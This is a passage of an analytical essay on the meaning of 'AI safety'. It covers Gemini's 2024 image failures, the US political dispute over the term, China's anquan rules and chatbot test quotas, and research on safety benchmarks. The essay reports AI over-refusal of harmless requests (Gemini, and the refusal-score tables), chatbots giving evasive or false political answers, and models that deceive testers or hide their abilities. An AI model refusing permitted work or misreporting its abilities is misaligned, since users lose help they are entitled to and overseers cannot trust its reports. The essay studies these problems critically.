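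On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president in charge, explained what had gone wrong. His staff had tuned the feature to avoid known failings of image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. They also wanted a request for football players, for example, to return a range of people, because Google has users all over the world. But the tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless requests as sensitive.

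OpenAI had made a similar adjustment to DALL·E 2 in 2022. The method is reasonable for "a chief executive", because the phrase leaves sex and race open and the model would otherwise follow its training pictures and draw white men. It makes less sense for "a German soldier in 1943", where the historical setting already largely determines both. Raghavan's account is credible on this point, because no company would set out to put black men in Nazi uniforms, and the pictures offended people who cared about racism at least as much as people who complained about "woke" technology.

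Andreessen did not believe that Gemini's pictures were a mistake. Ten months later he told the journalist Bari Weiss that AI companies had learned from social media and built a "censorship machine" from the start. "It's 100% intentional. That's how you get black George Washington at Google", he said, according to UnHerd (2024). The evidence partly supports him. Google's staff intended to change the racial mix of Gemini's pictures, as Raghavan said, but they did not intend the result and withdrew it within days of the complaints.

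Strictly speaking, the pictures of the founding fathers were a failure of bias mitigation, and the refusals were over-refusal. Both came to count as failures of AI safety because companies had been putting all such controls under that name. Axios used the pictures as its example of "guardrails" turned up too high, and reported that people on the right took them as proof that they couldn't trust AI from Google or OpenAI. The episode was also relevant to catastrophic-risk research, because it was another case of the cleaning robot's problem. A rich company with skilled engineers had tried to instil a simple preference, and the system applied it in cases that its makers would have immediately ruled out.

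### The advisory committee and the 2024 platform

On 5 March 2024, with the pictures still in the news, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a group of executives and academics who advised the White House, held a panel on what AI safety should include. One attendee told Albergotti that the discussion reflected a growing wish for the term to cover more than physical threats. The attendee feared that tying an inherently political subject, content moderation, to an unpolitical one, preventing biological weapons, would eventually lead conservatives to equate "AI safety" with "woke AI".

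The people Albergotti interviewed for his article on the term mostly agreed that it had grown too broad. Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to name their specific concerns, such as deepfakes, and guessed that "safety" already covered about as much as it could. His advice was the most practical, but it doesn't help when a law or an institute needs a title.

Yudkowsky and Mike Solana alleged a motive. Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a regular critic of content moderation, called the confusion "purposeful". He said that preventing the end of civilisation obviously had nothing to do with whether enough pictures of car mechanics showed Muslim women in headscarves, but that conflating the two helped people devoted to diversity programmes, who were good at handling bureaucracies. Yudkowsky said that most people who worked on AI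 bias had scorned extinction risk. He guessed that they were trying to broaden every term for preventing extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

Yudkowsky called this a guess, and neither man offered evidence of a plan. Nelson had argued openly for the wide meaning in the journal *Science*, on the ground that safe AI must also protect rights and democracy. Solana's claim about who benefited is better supported. In 2023 governments and donors were putting new money into "AI safety", and anyone whose subject fell outside the term had reason to want it included. If Krueger is right about their motives, extinction researchers had done much the same around 2015.

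Albergotti drew a comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers from physical harm. Nobody asks it to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He thought the people guarding against a nuclear accident or a home-made pathogen should not also be responsible for the diversity of pictures, because political anger about the pictures would damage the rest of their work. The comparison works better for agencies than for companies, whose engineers use the same classifiers and training for both jobs.

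Axios reported in June 2024 that Musk had led an effort to redefine "AI safety" as the removal of limits on offensive speech. He had told a conference in May that AI should not say untrue things, "even if those things are politically incorrect". Axios acknowledged that someone who thinks censorship is more dangerous than hate speech can consistently call this safety, but noted that Musk had limited the speech of X users who criticised him. By then "AI safety" could mean adding restrictions on speech, removing them, or something unconnected with speech, depending on the speaker.

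In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place they supported "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". They did not use the term "AI safety" or say which ideas they meant. They may have meant the order's provisions on equity or its general support for regulation. The description is hard to apply to the rule that a company must tell the government if its model can copy itself or help to make a biological weapon, but the platform made no exception for that rule. Trump revoked the whole order on the day he took office in January 2025.

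## China's single word for safety and security, 2023–2026

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and officials also use it for control over what people read. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean preventing a chatbot from insulting the Communist Party, a thief from stealing a model, or a system from escaping human control. Marc Andreessen's claim that "AI safety" and "AI censorship" were the same thing was wrong about the English term, but it is closer to the truth in Chinese.

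The words around *anquan* often settle its meaning. *Shipin anquan* is food safety, and *guojia anquan* is national security. Some other compounds are unfamiliar in English. "Content security" (*neirong anquan*) means keeping forbidden material offline, which a Western platform would call content moderation. "Ideological security" means protecting the Party's official beliefs. In *rengong zhineng anquan*, the phrase for "AI safety", the other words help a translator much less.

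Many foreigners read China's AI rules in translations by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In a note to CSET's translation of *Cybersecurity Technology*, a draft standard on labelling training data, the translator explains that anquan covers both senses that Lin and colleagues distinguish, protection from accidental harm and from deliberate harm. CSET used "safety" in the title of China's main standard for chatbots because it judged that the standard's drafters were mostly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems. The drafters' own English title uses "security". CSET's choice suits unplanned chatbot output, but it fits poorly with the standard's list of risks, which begins with incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes "safety/security" in *China’s Views on AI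 Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) wherever the context doesn't show which is meant.

English versions of China's Cybersecurity Law differ on whether one clause concerns safety or security. China's legislature added the clause in October 2025 as part of Article 20, the law's first article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the state is to "strengthen risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision". In the University of Hong Kong's page *China AI Governance Triangle*, the same clause ends in "security supervision". An English reader would probably imagine a product inspector in the first case and a police officer in the second. China Daily's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) used both words in one sentence, referring to "security risk monitoring" and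 "AI safety regulations".

The rest of the law supports translating the word as "security". Another new article puts cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and its "holistic view of national security", and *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described the change as embedding AI governance in a national security law. But Article 20 also mentions ethics and the healthy development of AI, which would fit "safety" well enough, so neither translation is wrong.

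### The rules of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, had issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before ChatGPT reached the public. Both sets required companies to carry out anquan evaluations. According to Sheehan, the evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights.

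In July 2023 the CAC and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which cover chatbots and image generators and took effect on 15 August. Article 4 begins by requiring adherence to the "Core Socialist Values" and banning content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or false and harmful. It then covers discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, other people's rights and health, and accuracy and transparency. The Measures do not address biological weapons or systems that escape control.

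A company that offers such a service to the public is responsible for its output as a producer of online content. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop generating that content, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass an anquan assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. China Law Translate's English version calls this a "security assessment", while CSET calls it a "safety assessment". Officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. The Measures exempt companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they do not cover the laboratory stage, which matters a good deal to people worried about loss of control.

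The final text was milder than the draft. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that other parts of the bureaucracy had objected to sacrificing the AI industry to censor chatbots. He had therefore expected lenient enforcement. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, however, entrepreneurs described officials who constantly tested their models and changed the limits of acceptable content from week to week.

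### Thirty-one risks and a pass mark

The Measures did not specify how a company should assess its chatbot. TC260, the committee under the CAC that writes cybersecurity standards, did so on 29 February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The document names 31 risks in five categories, which follow the order of Article 4. Companies test for these risks with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, and the table shows the calculated minimum number of questions for each category.

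| Category, in TC260's order | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or occupation | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
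| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical answers | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130, so a company can decide how to distribute the other 870 or more. The first category covers political content, but also violence and terrorism, which most chatbot companies anywhere would forbid. Discrimination has the highest minimum. Bias mitigation is part of anquan in practice, since a company has to test for bias before launching a chatbot. Weapons have no category of their own, so an answer that helped someone make a pathogen would have to count as promoting terrorism or as some other kind of illegal content.

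Companies also need two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the chatbot must refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two categories. The other contains questions it must not refuse, including questions about China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as sex, age and health. The chatbot therefore has to answer some political questions while staying within the limits of the first category.

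Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot. Its staff draw random samples from the training data and the question banks, and get these results.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 3,840 clean (96%) | 3,880 | Pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean | 98.5% | Pass |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 900 clean (90%) | 930 | Pass |
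| Answers, checked for keywords | 1,000 questions | 900 clean (90%) | 955 | Pass |
| Answers, checked by a classifier | 1,000 questions | 900 clean (90%) | 890 | Fail |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 questions | At least 285 refusals (95%) | 291 | Pass |
| Questions it must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 15 refusals (5%) | 24 | Fail |

The company needs ten more clean answers on the classifier test. The quickest way to get them is to make the chatbot more cautious, but it already exceeds the limit on over-refusal by refusing 8% of the questions it should answer. That limit exists because a chatbot that refused everything would pass all the other tests of its answers. The company would have to train the model on better answers or show that its classifier was flagging harmless ones.

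Because the samples are small, a chatbot that really refuses 6% of permitted questions would pass a test on a random sample of 300 about one time in four. The company may also run the whole assessment itself, but at least three responsible people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative and head of legal affairs, or their equivalents.

A 90% pass mark allows up to 100 failures in 1,000. That makes some sense for rude or biased answers but none for help with a pathogen, so the drafters evidently had content moderation in mind.

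In April 2025 the government issued a national version of TC260-003, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud company were among its drafters. The pass mark and refusal quotas stayed the same, but the drafters moved the list of 31 risks and the testing methods into appendices marked "for reference". The 90% pass mark is still among the main requirements, but the 95% and 5% refusal quotas now appear only in an appendix. The main text keeps the general rule that a chatbot must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The drafters also loosened the rule on users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. TC260-003 told companies to consider suspending service after three such entries in a row or five in a day, whereas the national version lets companies set the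 number.

### How loss of control entered Chinese documents

The general provisions of TC260-003 include one sentence quite different from the rest of the document, in which TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test to it. The first draft of the national version omitted the sentence, and the final requirements don't include it either.

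Chinese scientists had warned of these dangers earlier. In 2021 Wen Gao, the head of a large AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper which argued that a self-improving AGI would by default cause a catastrophe. The paper was important because Gao had once briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on AI. In September 2021 advisers to the science ministry included a call to keep AI "always under human control" in ethical norms. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Western colleagues in warning of extinction in October 2023. That month President Xi Jinping used the wording about human control in his Global AI Governance Initiative, and two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

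China gave up little by signing and might have lost a place in later negotiations by staying away. Sheehan found better evidence in a Party decision of July 2024, whose official English version promised "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and the prevention of biological hazards, while a separate section covers AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded that anquan here meant protection against large-scale disasters, not censorship. His inference from the clause's position is sound, but an official explainer made the meaning less clear by mentioning jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations while omitting loss of control.

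Two months later TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a catalogue of risks and possible remedies. In *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), the China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese press and Party language, translated a passage from the framework that doesn't rule out an AI that acquires resources, reproduces itself and competes with humans for control. The scenario comes at the end of a long list that includes leaked state secrets, racial discrimination, false answers and foreign governments cutting off the supply of AI components. The framework also lists the risk that faulty output could compromise "ideological security", so it uses the same word for ideological control and for preventing the loss of human control over AI.

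In May 2024 the start-up Zhipu AI became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge made in Seoul. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments to test their models. The Chinese title of the domestic commitments uses only the word anquan, but the English text uses "AI safety and security". The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025, presented itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does.

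TC260 released the second version of its framework on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it covered catastrophic risk much more fully than the first. The drafters warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. To guard against loss of control, they wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also addressed job losses, criminals retraining freely downloadable models, and emotional dependence on AI.

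Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the framework had brought existential risks into policy. A person of that name also helped draft TC260-003. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The word anquan covers all three aims. An American official who listed them together would probably be asked how social stability relates to human survival.

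### What binds and what doesn't

Chinese documents differ considerably in legal force, so a reader can learn little from a quotation about extinction without knowing what kind of document it comes from.

| Document | Force | Weapons misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding on public services, with penalties | Not mentioned |
| TC260-003, 2024 | Technical document for the required assessment | One sentence, with no test |
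| Framework 1.0 and 2.0, 2024–2025 | Guidance | Included, and much fuller in 2.0 |
| Companies' commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | General testing |
| National standard, 2025 | Recommended standard, used in filing | Absent from the requirements |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, 2026 | Law, but it commits the state rather than companies | Not specified |

The duties that carry penalties concern content, discrimination and individual rights, while nearly everything on catastrophe is advice or a promise. The line between binding and voluntary rules is less sharp in practice than in the table. A company may formally ignore a recommended standard, but the regulator uses it to judge the assessment that the Measures require, so a company with a public chatbot has strong reason to comply. Even then, CSET's translators doubted how far officials could enforce the national standard's stricter provisions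 while companies were releasing models so quickly.

The newest binding rules concern human-like chatbots, such as artificial companions. The CAC's December 2025 draft proposed requiring providers to warn users against excessive use and to intervene when someone showed signs of addiction. It also proposed banning content that endangers national security. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents. Framework 2.0 had mentioned emotional dependence as a risk ten months before the rules took effect. Its passages on loss of control have not led to comparable rules, although in 2026 China's economic planning agency called for faster work on an AI anquan "risk prevention and control framework", according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

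### An existing regulator, or a disguise for censorship

In September 2026, China and the United States announced an AI dialogue, which each government calls by a different name. What Chinese officials mean by anquan has mattered more since then. Western specialists have drawn opposite conclusions from the word's broad meaning.

Sheehan and Singer give the more hopeful account. China already has a regulator that tests chatbots, a committee that writes standards, and laws that let officials suspend a service. If the leadership decides that catastrophic risk is urgent, it can quickly add new tests to this system. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard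 for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

Some of the methods would also work against catastrophic risk. A company that already filters its training data for subversive material could filter out instructions for making nerve agents too. But neither a bank of 2,000 questions nor a list of 10,000 forbidden keywords is likely to expose a model that deceives its testers. The regulator's experience is in judging what a chatbot writes, and the missing sentence on long-term risk suggests that the existing system does not address catastrophic risk unless someone insists on it.

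Alex Colville is more suspicious in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He disputes the belief that China and the West now share the same concerns, a belief he attributes to Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and argues that the shared word conceals a system for protecting the Party. His best evidence is a set of sample questions, partly written by an organisation that had a leading part in drafting the standard. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. Ten of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 commitments had also contributed to the standard.

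Colville is right about the standard. CSET likewise describes a related standard on training data as covering physical safety, disinformation and the censorship of criticism of Party rule. Colville's inference from the standard to the companies' commitments is weaker. China has a limited number of large AI companies, so the same names would appear on both documents whatever the signatories meant. A company can comply with censorship rules and also sincerely test whether its model helps with weapons. Colville says that the question bank isn't designed for matters such as suicide or radicalisation, but the list of 31 risks includes extremism and harm to a person's physical or mental health.

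The concealment happens in English, when a translator writes "AI safety" and a reader who associates the term with Bostrom or Christiano assumes it means catastrophic risk. Nothing is hidden from Chinese readers, because TC260 put subversion at the top of a public list. Sheehan's account is consistent with this. He told Colville that for years China and the West had meant different things by the same term, and that only some recent documents used it for catastrophe. He added that deepfakes, which the CAC regulates, would fall outside that newer meaning.

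Officials also use anquan to argue against caution. Sheehan quotes a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and policy advisers repeat it when they discuss AI. In this sense of the word, China's greatest danger is falling behind the United States.

### What foreign testers count as safety

Foreigners who test Chinese models also encounter this ambiguity. The China Media Project asked three chatbots, from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's recommended some, but added official initiatives and advised appreciating the culture within the limits of national unity. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that any such process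 existed.

The test covered only three chatbots and a couple of questions, but the answers resemble what the sample questions would reward. The Chinese assessment counts a reply that avoids the subject as evidence of a model's safety, while Colville counts it as evidence against. He defends his use of the word by citing a Western definition of catastrophic risk that includes authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion. That definition connects censorship to catastrophe through state power, but it doesn't make a single evasive answer comparable to help with a pathogen.

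The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also tested DeepSeek's models for more than one kind of failure in 2025. It found that they were easier to jailbreak or hijack than American models and repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives more often. A newspaper could report either result as proof that Chinese AI is unsafe, though a model might easily fail one test and pass the other.

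People in the West also commonly treat political slant as a safety problem, but American critics of ChatGPT had to infer its makers' politics from its answers. The Chinese government publishes the political values it wants chatbots to follow and can suspend a chatbot that departs from them.

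## What papers labelled "safety" contain, and the case for a wide meaning, 2023–2026

A Chinese standards committee settled what *anquan* means for chatbots by publishing a list of 31 risks. Nobody has that authority over the English term "AI safety", so its meaning in research depends on what researchers publish under that name and how they test models for it.

### What 383 safety papers are about

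*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) questioned the common belief that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, finishing on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. To match, a paper had to mention AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage of a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy".

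The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential ones added 117. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read titles and abstracts, then full texts. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety reason for their work, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training pictures or blurred inputs. Next came lack of monitoring, which included attempts to see inside opaque systems. The next groups covered systems built to the wrong requirements, weak control over a system's goals, unsafe exploration, attacks with inputs designed to fool a model, and data that change over time. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included mathematical work on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and a few papers about extinction.

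Most of the published research addresses problems like the cleaning robot's, and only a small part concerns superintelligence. None of the review's eight kinds of risk is offensive speech or bias, and the InstructGPT paper appears as an example of research on control. The review shows that safety research is broad, but that it extends mostly into reliable engineering rather than content moderation.

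The search terms partly explain this result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and someone who writes about sorting mislabelled photographs may never have thought of the work as AI safety. The screening should have removed some such papers but probably not all. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most company reports, where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. Their count is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research is not mostly about extinction, but weaker evidence about what people who call themselves AI safety researchers work on.

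### Two circles of co-authors

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, had assumed until a few months earlier that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other", according to Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024).

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the distance between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were not about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. By keyword, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and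 609 mixed.

Among authors with at least two of these papers, 73.5% of safety authors' links were with other safety authors and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were with other ethics authors. The overall share of links within a group was 83.1%. It seems odd that the total is higher than both parts, but a link between the groups counts against each of them and only once in the total. For every such link, there were

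0.735 / 0.265 ≈ 2.8 safety links and 0.682 / 0.318 ≈ 2.1 ethics links,

and 4.9 out of 5.9 is 83.1%.

The separation is real, but that number overstates it. Roytburg and Miller describe the links within a group as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51%) had keywords from both lists. If the calculation leaves them out, as the description implies, it measures separation only among people who had worked on just one side.

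Roytburg and Miller also found that a few authors connect the two communities, since 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between them passed through the best-connected 1%. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the effect comes from how academics collaborate in general. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked within five co-authorship steps, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, which is better evidence of a gap. However, pairs of ethics authors were even less likely to be linked within five steps (15.0%).

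Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "guardrails", "safety filters" and "jailbreaking", while their ethics keywords include "content moderation" and "hate speech". Their instructions to the language model use a method for making chatbots less likely to produce harmful content as an example of a safety paper. Content moderation is therefore split between the two categories, and a paper on a filter against slurs could be classified as either, depending on the wording of its abstract.

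### What a safety benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to compare models. The simplest safety benchmark is a list of requests that a model should refuse, and the model's score is the share it refuses. HarmBench, which is widely used, tests whether models will help with behaviour that breaks laws or social norms. Another, SORRY-Bench, has 9,450 prompts.

These lists usually mix content moderation with catastrophic risk. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for dangerous biology, notes that HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and DoNotAnswer cover hate speech, harassment, cybercrime and weapons together. Suppose a list has 450 requests for insults and 50 for help with weapons. A model that complies with only the 50 weapons requests scores 90%, and so does one that complies with only 50 of the insult requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*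 (2026) objects to combining many subjects into one rate because this hides differences in how dangerous they are. Of the benchmarks it reviewed, 143 (68%) test only a single exchange with a model, and 79 (38%) base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

Some researchers do say which meaning they intend. In *AEGIS*, from the chip company Nvidia, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) list alignment, security, fairness, privacy and control among the parts of safety, then write, "we use safety to indicate content safety." They had 12 people label conversations between users and a chatbot under headings such as hate, violence, profanity, illegal weapons and privacy. The labels include 526 for profanity and 516 for illegal weapons, a balance that suits a moderation service but would be strange for research on preventing mass casualties.

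That sentence solves the problem for readers of the paper, but not for people who later see only a model's "safety" score. In *SAFETYANALYST*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) call the filtering of chatbot prompts "AI safety moderation", merging the two terms. Their system lists who might gain or suffer if a chatbot answered a request, then adds up the effects with adjustable weights. When they fitted the weights to 500 labelled prompts, defamation received the highest weight of any harmful action, above child harm and self-harm. Few people would rank harms in that order, and the result probably reflects which prompts were in the sample.

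Li and colleagues also declined to test their system on the AEGIS data, because Ghosh and colleagues' annotators had marked whether a conversation contained harmful material, while Li and colleagues wanted to know whether answering would be harmful. An angry, obscene request for a soup recipe could be unsafe by the first standard and safe by the second.

### How a model can score higher by refusing more

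A model can score well on a test that contains only harmful requests by refusing everything, even if it cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The table gives an invented example with 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones that resemble them, such as "How do I kill a weed?"

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score | Over-refusal | Balanced accuracy |
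|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before more training | 160 | 10 | 80% | 5% | 87.5% |
| After more training | 190 | 80 | 95% | 40% | 77.5% |
| Refuses everything | 200 | 200 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The extra training raises the safety score by 15 points, and a company could truthfully announce that. But the model now refuses 70 more harmless questions along with 30 more harmful requests. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, falls by ten points.

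Ghosh and colleagues' results include a real case, though with classifiers instead of chatbots. Their annotators labelled ambiguous conversations "Needs Caution". The researchers trained a strict classifier that treated these as unsafe and a permissive one that treated them as safe. On a test of 100 plainly dangerous prompts, the strict version caught all 100 and the permissive version caught 98. On a set of OpenAI's moderation data that also included harmless material, the strict version had a lower F1 score, 0.68 against 0.77. F1 combines how much forbidden material a classifier catches with how often the material it flags is actually forbidden. But on Ghosh and colleagues' own test data, the strict version scored higher, 0.85 against 0.76, so which classifier was safer depended on whose labels were used.

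F1 has a weakness of its own. R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of an AI system's actions are safe, labels 52.7% of its 571 records unsafe. For a program that always answers "unsafe", F1 depends only on the proportion π of unsafe records:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 ≈ 0.690.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that this would have beaten five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

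The obvious remedy is to test for over-refusal as well. OR-Bench tested 32 models on harmless prompts that look toxic and found that the models that blocked the most toxic prompts also tended to reject the most harmless ones. FORTRESS pairs each attack on a model's safeguards with a harmless counterpart, on subjects that include weapons and political violence, and scores both. The trade-off is not fixed, since FalseReject reduced over-refusal through training without making a model more compliant with harmful requests. By early 2024, China's assessment for chatbots had quotas both for questions they should refuse and for questions they should answer, which made it better designed in this respect than a benchmark of harmful prompts alone.

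### "Safetywashing"

Another problem is that a model may score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable overall. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, run by co-author Dan Hendrycks.

They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined them into one capability score per model using principal component analysis. This standard method weights the tests so that the combined score captures as much of the difference between models as possible, in this case 70.8%.

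Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. Ren and colleagues arranged every test so that a higher score meant a safer model, and treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

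| What the test is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of models that know more than people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Absence of stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resistance to people's jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
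| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half the benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined tracked general capability closely. Tests from alignment research and work on supervising superhuman systems mostly measured it, while tests on bias and jailbreaks, the closest to a content moderator's work, measured something else. These results fit poorly with the assumption that research on advanced AI is the serious part of safety and bias the fashionable part. Ren and colleagues concluded that alignment theory was a counterproductive guide to safety research.

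That conclusion goes too far. QuALITY and GPQA, a similar test, contain hard questions on which researchers try out methods such as debate, and more capable models do better on hard questions. The correlation shows that a high GPQA score is no sign of safety, but it doesn't show that the debate experiments are worthless. Ren and colleagues themselves say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

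Ren and colleagues' warning about publicity is more convincing. BBQ, a test for social bias, has one section of ambiguous questions and another where the text supplies the answer. Scores on the second section correlate with capability at 76.8%, and BBQ's makers present that section as a comparison, yet Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result. Ren and colleagues blame public relations, grant applications, and a habit of counting whatever a famous safety researcher publishes as safety.

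These results are dated because they describe models from 2024 and earlier. Later audits have examined similar questions using different tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* examined benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Its correlations with capability are among its firmest results, though its checks on fresh data had limited statistical power. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether HarmBench still measures a tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. Even a test that aims at the right quality can fail to distinguish between current models if nearly all of them do well on it.

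Newer test collections often still use the single label "safety". *DeepSight* (2026) describes a toolkit that tests for both harmful content and "frontier" risks, such as knowledge useful for weapons or a model's willingness to hide its abilities. It turns each frontier result into a "safety rate" and averages these rates to rank 14 models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came first for not hiding its abilities but last on WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful for weapons. No model led on more than two of the tests, so the average is a poor guide to which of these failures a model has.

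### The argument for one wide meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a wide meaning of "AI safety", under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The harms include bias, misinformation, invasion of privacy, the use of artists' work without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies, as well as terrorism and loss of control.

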